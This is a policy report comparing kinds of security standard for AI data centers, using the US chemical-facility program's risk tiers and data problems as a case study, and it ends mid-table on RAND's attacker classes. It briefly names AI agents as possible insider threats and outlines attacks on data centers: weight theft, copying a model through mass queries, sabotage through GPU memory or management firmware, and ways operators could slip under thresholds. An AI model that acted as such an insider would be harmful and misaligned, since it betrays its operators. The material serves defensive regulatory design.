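# Prescriptive and risk-based performance security standards for AI data centers

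## Kinds of security standard and what an AI data center protects

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. A security standard sets out what the operator must do, or must achieve, to keep attackers from stealing the models, corrupting them or taking them out of service. The United States has had security rules for chemical plants and nuclear sites for years, but for AI data centers it mostly has drafts. One draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, found a lack of established standards written specifically for these sites. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a standard from the research organization RAND, on another for sites that face attack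 by foreign states, and on a framework from NIST's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The drafters must choose between listing the measures that every site must install and stating the result that every site must reach, a choice that regulators of other dangerous industries have argued over for decades.

### One problem written as four rules

A regulator could write at least four kinds of rule to keep unauthorized people out of the server hall, the room where the computers are.

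- Every entrance has a vestibule with two doors, and the inner door stays locked until the outer one has closed.
- The operator detects any unauthorized person at an entrance within 30 seconds and stops that person short of the servers. (The figure is purely illustrative.)
- The operator works out how an intruder could get in, writes a plan to prevent it, follows the plan and reviews it every year.
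- The operator keeps intruders out, and pays a penalty if one gets in.

The vestibule rule is a prescriptive standard, which requires a facility to take a specific measure. The 30-second rule is a performance standard, or outcome standard, which sets the required result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. The planning rule is a management-based requirement, which makes the operator assess its own risks and then write and follow a plan to deal with them. The penalty rule is a general duty.

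Suppose a site has no vestibule, but its only entrance has a floor-to-ceiling turnstile and two guards, day and night. It fails the vestibule rule, however good the guards are. It passes the 30-second rule if the guards catch the people testers send in. It passes the planning rule if the guards are in the plan and actually at their posts, and an official thinks the plan is sound. Under the penalty rule, nothing happens until somebody gets through. Now suppose another site has an excellent vestibule, but the night shift props both doors open to move equipment. An inspector who comes at ten in the morning will find that the site fully complies with the vestibule rule.

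### Means or ends, narrow or broad

The National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government on science, offers a tidier way to sort such rules in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The US pipeline safety agency had asked for a comparison of "prescriptive" and "performance-based" rules for industries in which accidents are rare and disastrous. The study draws on cases from pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom. It concluded that the two labels were part of the problem because people used them inconsistently.

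So the committee asked two other questions about each rule. The first is whether it requires a means (an action to take) or an end (a result to reach). The second is whether it targets one contributor to the problem or the whole problem. The committee calls these two types "micro" and "macro", meaning narrow and broad. The examples below come from the study's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

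| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Performance: show that everyone can leave a building in a set time; keep an emission below a limit |
| **Broad** | Management-based: analyze threats and risks; set up and run a safety management program | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards |

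The server hall rules fit this grid, with one adjustment. A real planning duty would cover every way of attacking the site, not only those that involve the door.

Prescriptive rules are easy to follow and check. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities and made over 20,000 inspections a year, since an inspector with a standard checklist can often visit several facilities in a day. Small firms also tend to like these rules. When the pipeline agency required local gas utilities to set up their own risk-management programs, many complained that they had too few engineers and would rather have specific instructions. But one measure rarely suits every site, and the rule keeps requiring it after a better one is available. The regulator also has to understand the hazard well enough to specify how to address it.

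A performance standard leaves room for cheaper or newer methods, but it works only if somebody can measure the result. New Zealand adopted flexible performance standards for buildings, and enforcement failed because the wording was too vague for officials to establish whether a building met them. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2002), a report by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead on a Harvard workshop, compares two standards for plants growing beside railroad tracks. The loose one requires that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, and the tight one requires that they stay at least three feet from the track. The tight standard is easy to check with a tape measure, but it leaves the railroad little to decide.

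A performance standard can leave firms with no choice in how they comply. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut a tailpipe limit by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers could comply only by using a catalytic converter, so the standard temporarily worked much like an order to fit one. Some firms also learn to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem.

Management-based requirements suit hazards that a regulator cannot list in advance, because they arise from how a particular site works. The United States added such a requirement for offshore drilling in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and critics blamed a habit of merely checking compliance with narrow rules. Someone has to judge the plans that sites produce under these requirements, which takes expertise. The British and Norwegian offshore regulators oversee fewer than 500 facilities,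 yet they keep relatively large expert staffs, and a British inspection visit can take days. Without that expertise, a plan may become paperwork with little relation to practice, which some in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping."

A general duty directly addresses the harm that matters and can cover whatever the other rules missed. It is a poor sole defense against disasters because the penalty comes afterwards, a bankrupt firm may never pay it, and managers who do not expect an accident will spend too little on preventing one.

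Researchers have tested little of this. The committee wrote that claims about the merits of each type are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research comparing them across problems is lacking. At the workshop sixteen years earlier, several participants thought performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of situations, but the group recognized that it had little evidence for that. In guidance that the committee reviewed, the White House nevertheless told agencies that performance standards are "generally preferred to design standards."

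Part of the difficulty is that disasters are rare. If a new rule halves the yearly chance of a disaster at a group of sites, from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent with the rule and about 82 percent without it. A regulator therefore learns very little about the rule from ten years without a disaster.

The committee's cases concerned accidents, so its conclusions may not carry over to security, where a competent thief looks for the weak point that inspectors skip. The literature is also less independent than it looks, because Cary Coglianese, a law professor, sat on the committee and co-wrote the workshop report, along with much of the other work in this field. The four-way scheme is useful for naming the kinds of standard, but its lists of pros and cons are better treated as hypotheses.

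The committee did establish that regulators mix the types. Coglianese (2019), in slides also titled *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, reported that all the regulators in the case studies used every kind of rule. The North Sea countries, which have a reputation for flexible planning rules, had about as many rules overall as the United States.

One common mixture is the equivalence route, which lets an operator replace a listed measure with another shown to protect as well. The site with the guards and the turnstile could use it to avoid the vestibule rule. An equivalence route reduces the worst problem with a prescriptive standard, but it brings back some of the work the standard was supposed to save. Someone has to prove that each substitute protects as well, officials have to assess it, and inspectors can no longer use the same checklist at every site.

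### Why "risk-based" is a separate choice

None of this settles whether a dangerous site should face stricter demands than a fairly harmless one. The phrase "risk-based performance standard" runs the two matters together, and the committee found "risk-based" in use as simply another name for narrow performance rules. But a regulator can sort facilities into risk tiers, classes that set how demanding the requirements are, and then apply any kind of rule to them. For the server hall, the combinations might look like this:

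| | Same for every site | Stricter for riskier sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | A vestibule at every server hall | A vestibule everywhere, plus a staffed guard post in the top tier |
| **Performance** | Detection within 30 seconds everywhere | Detection within 30 seconds in the top tier, within five minutes in the bottom one |

The committee's checklists for rule writers treat the matter the same way. The checklist for prescriptive rules includes whether different categories of firm should use different means, and the one for performance rules includes whether the required level should vary with a facility's age or size. Coglianese and colleagues likewise list performance standards and tiered standards as two distinct meanings of performance-based regulation.

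Sorting by risk creates a problem under any kind of rule, because tiers need thresholds and firms can arrange to fall below them. The National Academies committee cites research on risk-management rules for hazardous chemicals in which some smaller firms stored chemicals off-site to stay under the regulated amount. This increased the danger because some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions.

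### The chemical program and its label

The United States ran a tiered security program for chemical plants for sixteen years. Congress authorized it in October 2006, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Summary of Public Comments Received on the Draft Risk Based Performance Standards*, and the department issued the rule, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), or CFATS, the following April. Officials placed each high-risk facility in one of four risk tiers, with the highest risks in Tier 1. Each facility had to meet 18 security outcomes, called risk-based performance standards, which officials applied more strictly in the higher-risk tiers. Each facility also had to write a site security plan stating the measures it would use to meet the standards, and inspectors checked the facility against that plan. The program's legal authority lapsed in July 2023, but the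 rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

Congress and the department both used the word "performance" for this, but it fits only partly. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) provides a test by distinguishing three stages at which a rule can intervene in a firm's work. Management-based rules intervene when the firm plans, prescriptive rules when it acts, and performance rules when it produces output.

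Most of what CFATS required of a facility was planning. The facility had to assess its own vulnerabilities, write down a measure to address each one, submit the plan for approval, audit itself against the plan every year, and send in new risk data two or three years after approval. The required outcomes were loosely defined. For example, a facility had to delay an attack "for a sufficient period of time," but no number of minutes was specified. Several of the 18 outcomes were management duties, such as training staff, keeping records and putting an official in charge of security. The pipeline agency had also used the performance label for its own planning rules, and the National Academies committee objected to that use.

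The word still had some meaning, because officials judged plans against the outcomes. They could disapprove a plan that fell short of the standards, but the regulation barred them from disapproving one because of the presence or absence of a particular measure. CFATS was a management-based program with risk tiers and loosely worded outcomes. A regulator of AI data centers can learn a good deal from it about reviewing and inspecting plans, but much less about measuring security results.

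### What is inside an AI data center

The things that need protection in an AI data center are less familiar than the tanks at a chemical plant, and several of them cannot be protected by a rule about doors.

The main equipment is accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known type. Operators put many accelerators in each server and rack. Very fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network connects the racks, so tens of thousands of chips can work on a single model. Guo and Tomlinson list several families of accelerator besides GPUs, including Google's and Amazon's own designs, and note that companies increasingly develop custom chips.

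A separate management network runs alongside this. Each server has a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart the machine remotely, change how it starts up and update its firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. The controller works independently of the operating system, so administrators can use it even when the server has frozen. This independence also makes it attractive to attackers, since malicious firmware can bypass many ordinary defenses and survive reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the disk.

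The storage systems hold training data, model weights and checkpoints. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training so that training can resume after a fault. Developers save checkpoints often, so a thief who can't get the finished weights might steal a recent checkpoint instead.

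An AI data center also protects its building, power supply and cooling, together with the control systems that run them, which engineers call operational technology. The NIST draft mentions all of these but covers only the computing environment. NIST has a companion effort for the rest.

Existing computer-security standards cover some of this equipment better than the rest. A control is a single security measure or requirement, and NIST publishes a large general catalog of controls, SP 800-53. An overlay is a set of additions and fixed values that adapts such a catalog to one kind of system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends using an overlay or a similar profile until an AI-specific standard exists. Drafters of the overlay or profile would start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and record where accelerator networks and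 management networks need something different.

A standard for these sites has three harms to prevent, and they differ in how easily anyone can notice them.

Theft mainly means copying a model's weights. An outsider might do this over the network, or an employee or contractor might do it from inside. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders. An attacker can also take much of a model's value without touching the weights, by sending the model a very large number of queries and training an imitation on the answers. Copying leaves the original in place, so an operator may not know it has happened.

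Sabotage means corrupting the training data, weights or equipment to make the model faulty. For example, researchers have shown that an attacker can badly reduce a model's accuracy by disturbing a GPU's memory. Sabotage is hard to distinguish from accidental faults because some defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests and then produce wrong results without warning, which is known as silent data corruption.

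Loss of service is the easiest harm to see. Attackers can cause it by flooding a model with requests that take a lot of computing to answer, or by attacking the power and cooling. Even without an attacker, hardware in very large sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a single server failing can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation works relatively well when the regulated firms differ a lot from one another and their results are hard to monitor. AI data centers seem to meet both conditions, at least for theft and sabotage. But the argument rests on cases from food safety, chemical accidents and pollution, where no one was trying to defeat the firms' plans.

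The protection a system needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system should withstand at each level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026) describes an SL5 system as one that would have a plausible chance of defeating even the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers.

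## How the US chemical security program sorted facilities by risk

Before asking for security plans, CFATS officials had to decide which of tens of thousands of sites were dangerous enough to regulate. Each facility first checked its stocks against a list of chemicals. Those that held enough of any listed chemical filled in an online survey. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) turned the answers into a risk score, then either put the facility in one of the four tiers or released it from the program.

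### From a list of chemicals to a tier

DHS's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) lists 322 "chemicals of interest" and their screening threshold quantities, the amounts at which a facility must report. According to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the branch of DHS that later ran the program, the drafters had little time and drew on lists that other federal agencies already used.

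Some chemicals have more than one threshold because DHS considered three main kinds of attack. In a release, the attacker releases or detonates the chemical at the facility. In a theft, someone steals it to make a weapon. In sabotage, someone tampers with a chemical that the facility ships so that it mixes with water and gives off toxic gas. The amounts below come from CISA's fact sheet *Top Regulated Chemicals of Interest* (2019), a copy of DHS's *Appendix A to Part 27* and, for propane, DHS answers published by Government Technology.

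| Chemical | Release threshold | Theft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 2,500 lb | 500 lb |
| Nitric acid | 15,000 lb | 400 lb |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 lb | none |
| Propane | 60,000 lb | none |
| Hydrogen peroxide | none | 400 lb |

A hypothetical plant that makes cleaning products and keeps three one-ton cylinders of chlorine, 6,000 pounds in all, would exceed both the release and theft thresholds for chlorine. If the same chlorine were in a fixed tank, only the release threshold would matter, because under the Code of Federal Regulations, facilities count theft chemicals only when they are in packaging meant for transport. Chlorine in a mixture counts toward the release threshold at concentrations of 1 percent or more and toward the theft threshold at 9.77 percent or more.

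The plant has 60 days from acquiring the chlorine to submit the survey, called a Top-Screen. The plant reports its location, its chemicals, their quantities and how it stores them. A company officer, or someone the officer designates, must certify that the answers are accurate. If the plant fails to file, DHS can presume it is high-risk, fine it and order it to stop operating.

The sorting began with some exclusions that had little to do with how much of a chemical a site held. Congress left public water systems out of the program, along with certain ports, military sites and nuclear sites, so a water system with the same three cylinders would have no obligations to DHS under the program. *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* (Anderson, 2019) notes that DHS also postponed the reporting deadline for farms, ranches and golf courses until further notice.

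DHS then estimated the plant's risk, using a separate model for each kind of attack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the method in April 2013. For a release, DHS assumed that the attacker let the chlorine out at the plant, and estimated the risk to people living nearby. For a theft, DHS assumed that the thief used the chlorine at an unspecified place where it would do the most harm.

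Officials meant the score to reflect three estimates: consequence (the harm a successful attack would do), threat (how likely someone is to attempt an attack) and vulnerability (how likely an attempted attack is to succeed). A common way to combine such estimates is to multiply them. With made-up numbers, a 2 percent yearly chance of an attempt, a 50 percent chance of success and 1,000 deaths from a successful attack would give a score of 10. The score is useful only for ranking sites, because nobody really knows the yearly chance of an attack on a particular chlorine plant.

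If the score was high enough, the plant received a preliminary tier and had 90 days to submit a security vulnerability assessment, which described its critical assets and weak points. DHS then confirmed the tier, changed it or released the plant from the program. By 2018, DHS had shortened the process. It set the tier mainly from the Top-Screen, then asked for the vulnerability assessment and security plan together.

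### How many facilities the program kept

Most facilities that filed a Top-Screen were told they were not high-risk and had no further duties unless their chemical holdings changed. The 2015 counts come from GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), the 2018 counts from GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), and the 2023 counts from GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

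| Date | Facilities in the pool | High-risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | about 40,000 | about 4,400 | 11% |
| April 2015 | about 37,000 | about 2,900 | 8% |
| February 2018 | 29,195 | 3,500 | 12% |
| 2023 | about 45,000 | about 3,200 | 7% |

The last two rows have different denominators, so the sharp drop between them doesn't show that the share of dangerous sites fell. The 29,195 are the facilities that DHS had assessed with a new method by February 2018. The 45,000 are all the facilities that DHS believed were producing, using or storing hazardous chemicals in 2023. Just over 40,000 facilities had filed a Top-Screen at some point by mid-2018, and high-risk facilities were already only about 9 percent of that number.

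In January 2013, 3,495 facilities had a final tier. Only 117 were in Tier 1, the top tier, with 406 in Tier 2, 1,040 in Tier 3 and 1,932 in Tier 4. About 90 percent had a tier because they held chemicals that could be stolen. The other 10 percent had one because of the risk of sabotage, or of a toxic cloud or explosion at the site.

### What the score left out

In 2013 GAO found that the score left out data it was supposed to include. DHS used no vulnerability data, so it treated every facility as equally easy to attack. It also used no threat data for the 90 percent of tiered facilities that were tiered for theft, so their ranking depended on consequence alone.

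Even DHS's measure of consequence was incomplete. It counted deaths and injuries but not economic damage, although the department's own regulation covers "critical economic assets." The theft model assumed that casualties would occur at an unspecified place away from the site, so neither the facility's neighbors nor its guards affected the result. The result depended mostly on the kind and amount of chemical.

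DHS asked facilities about their guards, alarms and computer security but did not use what they said to assess risk, because officials had noticed that owners overstated or understated their weaknesses and nobody was checking the answers. Officials left threat out of the theft model, arguing that they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical. GAO pointed out that the sabotage model included threat despite the same problem. The threat data that DHS did use were five years old, and the officials running CFATS had not known that another DHS program updated those data every year.

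There is a decent case for keeping vulnerability out of the tier, though. If the chlorine plant hired guards and DHS moved it to a lower tier as a reward, the plant could then let the guards go, because the lower tier required less security. DHS officials told GAO that they did not expect to move facilities between tiers for improving their security. This avoided that problem, but a facility that wanted a lower tier could get one only by changing its chemicals.

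DHS also made ordinary mistakes. In 2011, four years into the program, its managers learned that the release model contained wrong data, which had put about 250 facilities under stricter demands than they should have faced. Correcting the data lowered those facilities' tiers, and about 100 of them then left the program. In 2012 officials found that the model ignored population density for about 150 facilities in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. They expected this error to affect two facilities and change the tier of neither.

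### Wrong distances and missing reports

A better formula would still have depended on what facilities reported. For toxic chemicals, the most important figure they reported was the distance of concern, which is how far from the site a gas cloud could cause death or serious injury after short exposure. Facilities calculated this distance themselves with a free online tool from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). DHS used it to estimate how many people an attack might kill.

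One facility held more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, over twenty times the reporting threshold, and gave its distance as 0.9 miles. GAO redid the calculation following DHS's instructions and found that the distance should have been at least 2.4 miles. The number of people at risk depends on the area within that radius, which the correction increased from about 2.5 square miles to about 18. If people lived evenly across the larger area, the facility had left out about six of every seven.

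GAO checked a random sample of 475 of the 36,811 facilities and estimated that more than 2,700 facilities, or at least 44 percent of those with a toxic chemical above the threshold, had reported the wrong distance. Both figures are deliberately cautious, taken from the low ends of wide ranges. GAO's central estimate was 4,173 of 7,749 facilities, or about 54 percent. More than half of the wrong distances were too short.

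Part of the explanation may be that the EPA and DHS wanted different numbers from the same tool. The EPA regulates accidents, so it lets facilities count dikes and enclosures that would contain a spill. DHS was concerned with attackers and told facilities to leave such protections out. A manager who copied the EPA figure into the DHS form would have unintentionally reported too short a distance.

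DHS checked Top-Screens only from facilities it had already judged high-risk. The checks would therefore miss any facility that had understated its risk enough to avoid that designation, even though they covered facilities that had overstated their risk by mistake.

The distances were often wrong, but it is unclear how much this distorted the tiers. DHS reran the sampled facilities through its own system and reported that only one might be in the wrong category. Extrapolated nationwide, this means about 85 facilities, with a range from 2 to 543, and GAO could not confirm the result because it had no access to the system. There is therefore little evidence that many facilities escaped regulation because of the wrong distances.

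Some facilities never filed. In 2013 DHS compared its records with the EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 facilities that seemed to be missing. Nearly half had already filed, and hundreds more were exempt, closed or below the thresholds, but 1,056 did have to report. By April 2015 DHS had judged 24 of those high-risk and was still assessing 44. That is a much lower rate than among the facilities that filed unprompted, which suggests that DHS had already found most of the dangerous sites, or at least most of those known to the EPA. State records were harder to get, and only 14 of the 50 states had sent DHS the facility lists it asked for.

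### The redesign and its results

DHS rebuilt the method between 2013 and 2016. It first commissioned a review from the Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute, a government-funded research center, which made 44 recommendations. Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked on a new scoring system, and Sandia National Laboratories worked on a model of economic damage. According to GAO, by May 2018 DHS had addressed or was working on 39 of the recommendations. The other five concerned which chemicals the program covered and required a formal change to the regulation.

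In October 2016, DHS introduced a new Top-Screen in which facilities no longer had to report a distance of concern. They reported the facts about their chemicals, and DHS modeled the affected area itself. Staff also began checking nearly every submission by hand before assigning a tier, and by February 2018 they had rejected 1,956, mostly for common reporting errors. To address the old errors, DHS reviewed the toxic-release facilities, identified the 158 that could do the greatest harm and reassessed them all.

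These look like the right repairs. Asking sites for their inventories and doing the modeling centrally removes a class of mistakes, and inspectors can later compare an inventory with what is on site. GAO had also wanted an independent review of the finished method. The review is less convincing because Sandia, which completed the verification in January 2017, had helped build part of the method, although other government bodies and some facility owners also reviewed it.

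DHS then reassessed its existing facilities under the new system. Of the 3,500 facilities that were high-risk in February 2018, 265 were new to the program, 889 had reported before but had not been given a tier, and 1,345 had moved from one tier to another. That leaves about 1,000 that kept their old tier. Another 430 facilities lost their tier, so little more than a third of those that previously had a tier stayed in it. Chemical Facility Security News (2017), a specialist blog, reported similar early figures from a DHS webinar, with 35 percent keeping their tier and 51 percent changing tier.

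Some facilities changed tier because they had bought or got rid of chemicals since their last report. Much of the remaining movement came from modeling choices, such as how to count stolen quantities and where to place the population around a site. Facilities moved to both higher and lower tiers. Nobody can tell whether the new tiers were more accurate than the old ones, because there is no independent list of correct tiers to compare them with and there were no attacks to learn from. The results do show that a facility's tier depended heavily on the method, which matters a good deal to an owner who has just paid for the fences that the old tier required.

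### Leaving the program

A facility that materially changed its operations had to submit a new Top-Screen within 60 days. It could also ask DHS to reconsider whether it was high-risk, and DHS had 45 days to answer. If a facility reported removing a chemical, DHS confirmed the removal.

Suppose the chlorine plant is in Tier 4 and its owner wants to leave the program. Keeping one large cylinder on site instead of three would cut the plant's stock to 2,000 pounds, which is below the release threshold but still four times the theft threshold. Holding at most three 150-pound cylinders would cut it to 450 pounds, below both thresholds. The owner may not need to go that far, because a smaller stock could lower the plant's score enough for DHS to remove it from the program even if it is still above a threshold.

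DHS initially classed about 7,800 facilities as high-risk, but 4,425 were still in the program in July 2012. Spaulding (2012), a senior DHS official, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that more than 1,800 facilities had completely removed their listed chemicals since the program began, and that more than 900 others had cut them enough to stop being high-risk. DHS's *Statement for the Record* (2013) reported that more than 3,000 had eliminated, reduced or modified their holdings.

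DHS presented the departures as one of the program's successes. Barbosa, an executive at the security contractor G4S, wrote in *Measuring Industry Progress after CFATS* (2012) that they "undoubtedly made America safer," but offered no evidence beyond the departures themselves.

The numbers support a weaker claim because they are totals without a comparison group, and some of these facilities would have changed their chemicals without the program. According to CISA's *CFATS Monthly Statistics*, facilities typically lose high-risk status by removing a chemical, holding less of it, switching to a weaker concentration, or being sold or closed. A plant that closes because its product stopped selling loses that status for reasons unrelated to security.

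The totals also don't show where the chemicals went. If a plant replaces chlorine with something harmless, the danger is gone, whatever the owner's motive. If it uses as much chlorine as before but takes smaller, more frequent deliveries, the worst possible cloud at the site shrinks, which makes the neighbors safer, but more trucks carry chlorine past other people's houses. If it moves its spare cylinders to a warehouse, most of the risk moves with them. The thresholds apply to each site separately, so six plants with 450 pounds each could hold 2,700 pounds in total without any of them having to report. Concentration limits create the same loophole. Hydrogen peroxide counts only at 35 percent or above, so a user who switches from 36 percent to 34 no longer has to report it, though the hazard is almost the same.

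So the departures probably improved safety around sites that had held large stocks of toxic or flammable chemicals, because a smaller stock there means a smaller disaster. The case is much weaker for theft, which was the reason for about 90 percent of the tiers. Splitting a stock among more places, or into containers that are easier to carry, may not make it harder to steal. Some owners surely arranged their stocks to stay under the limits, as smaller firms did under the hazardous-chemical rules that the National Academies committee described, but DHS's totals do not separate them from owners who gave up a dangerous chemical for good. The program's own records might have helped to settle the question, but CISA no longer kept the old data in a readily accessible form when GAO asked to review them for its 2026 report.

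## Sorting AI data centers by risk

An AI data center has no single stock that its operator can count and officials can later recount, as they could with the cylinders at a chlorine plant. To sort sites into risk tiers, a regulator could look at their computing power, the abilities of their models, whether they hold complete model weights, which other services depend on them, or which attackers they should withstand. These measures can rank the same sites differently. The following example uses three invented sites with realistic figures.

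| | Training campus | Serving site | Cloud site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | 400 megawatts | 30 megawatts | 60 megawatts |
| **Accelerators** | 200,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| **Models on site** | Full weights and checkpoints of a leading developer's best model, about 2 terabytes a copy | Full weights of the same model | Customers' own small models, and models that anyone can download |
| **Work** | Trains new models | Runs the finished model for customers | Mostly ordinary computing, including for hospitals and a payments company |

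### Computing power and megawatts

Electricity use is the easiest measure to check because the utility meters it. Outsiders can also estimate computing capacity. According to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

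But not every megawatt goes to AI. The cloud site's accelerators might use 8 of its 60 megawatts. Counting accelerators would solve that problem, but the regulator would have to trust the operator's count or send someone to inspect the site. Sales and customs records are an imperfect check. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

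An operator could also stay under a 100-megawatt threshold by building two 90-megawatt sites a few miles apart and linking them. The regulator could add up the capacity of all the sites used for one model, but it would first have to find out what each site is used for.

The units also change. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of its TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter. Counting arithmetic operations instead of chips only partly solves this problem. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips.

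### How quickly a computing threshold goes stale

Suppose a regulator decides that a certain level of AI capability is dangerous, works out that training a model that capable takes 100,000 of today's accelerators for three months, and puts every site with at least that many accelerators in the top tier. How long would that threshold stay meaningful?

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research secrets, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, the computing needed would halve three times in two years, and the same model would take 12,500 accelerators. The serving site, which has 15,000, could then train the model if it stopped serving customers, yet it would be far below the threshold.

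A more recent figure looks much larger. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

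It would be a mistake to put that 13 straight into the threshold. Two years at that rate is a 169-fold drop, which would turn 100,000 accelerators into about 600. But the figure is for the cost of running a model, not training one, and cost isn't computing power. Roughly speaking,

cost of an answer = operations needed × cost per operation × seller's markup.

A 13-fold fall could come from 4 times fewer operations, each 1.5 times cheaper, with a markup about 2.2 times smaller. Only the drop in operations would affect a threshold that counts operations. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year and likewise attributed it to a mixture of economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year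 two years later, possibly because companies briefly charge a higher markup for a new ability.

So 13-fold is probably an upper limit on how fast the computing needed to run a model of given ability is falling. The eight-month halving, a little under threefold a year, is a better guide for training, though its data end in 2023. Even at that slower rate, a fixed threshold would be eight times too high after two years.

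The 100,000-accelerator threshold would also be too low for a regulator worried about foreign states stealing the best models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year. After two years at that rate, a leading training run would use 25 times as much, and the threshold would cover many sites well behind the leaders. This regulator would need to keep raising the threshold, while one worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making weapons, would need to keep lowering it.

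### The models and their weights

Measuring the models directly avoids some of these problems. Developers test their own models, and government evaluators can repeat the tests if they have access. The data center operator is often badly placed to test them, because a company that rents out racks may not know what its tenants are running.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a Capabilities Index, which put OpenAI's o1-mini at about 137 in September 2024, with a 90 percent range of 133 to 138. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, so that five-point range equals about four months of progress. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so a rule with a threshold of, say, 150 points would have to specify which version it used.

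A developer could stay under a capability threshold by testing a model before its final training or without the tools that customers will use. It might also cross the threshold later without meaning to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after the main training can greatly improve a model at low cost. Some of them, such as better prompts and supporting software, don't change the weights, so a site could move into a higher tier while storing the same weights as before.

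Whether a site holds full weights is a simpler question and closely related to the harm from theft. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the developer has already published the weights, guarding one copy doesn't keep them secret, so the downloadable models at the cloud site shouldn't count.

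The developer should know where its weights are, although Thiergart (2025) said in the conference talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept them on laptops. Inspectors could search for very large files and read the access logs, but a regulator would need to define a full copy. An operator could split the weights between two buildings and say that neither has the model. It could also store the numbers less precisely, which might shrink a 2-terabyte file to half a terabyte and leave a model nearly as good, or hold only a checkpoint from the last week of training. A sensible definition would include all of these and count a split copy at every site that holds a part.

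Sorting data centers by the weights they hold also misses some of what a spy would want. A new training method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such secrets are spread across documents, devices and people's heads. A security tier for data centers can't do much to stop an engineer from revealing them in conversation.

### Services that depend on the site

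If hospitals lose their records when a site goes down, the site matters even if it has no valuable model. The cloud site is probably the most important of the three by this measure. The early CFATS risk score left out economic damage, and an AI program based only on model weights would have a similar gap.

The operator knows its direct customers but often not who depends on them, so the regulator would have to ask the hospitals and the payments company how long they could manage without the site. A customer might say it has a backup elsewhere that nobody has ever tried switching to, and an operator that wanted a lower tier would have little reason to question the claim. Dependence on the site changes more slowly than the models do, usually when somebody signs a contract or moves a system.

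The training campus could matter in this way too, even with no outside customers. Thiergart argued that once AI does much of AI research, a few weeks of sabotage might set a developer back permanently. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to treat a campus as unimportant just because nobody would notice an outage that day.

### The attacker to withstand

RAND's scale instead sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity," OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them.

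| Class | People | Time and budget | Advantages at the start | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days, up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random |
| **OC2:** professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, but no access to the target | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
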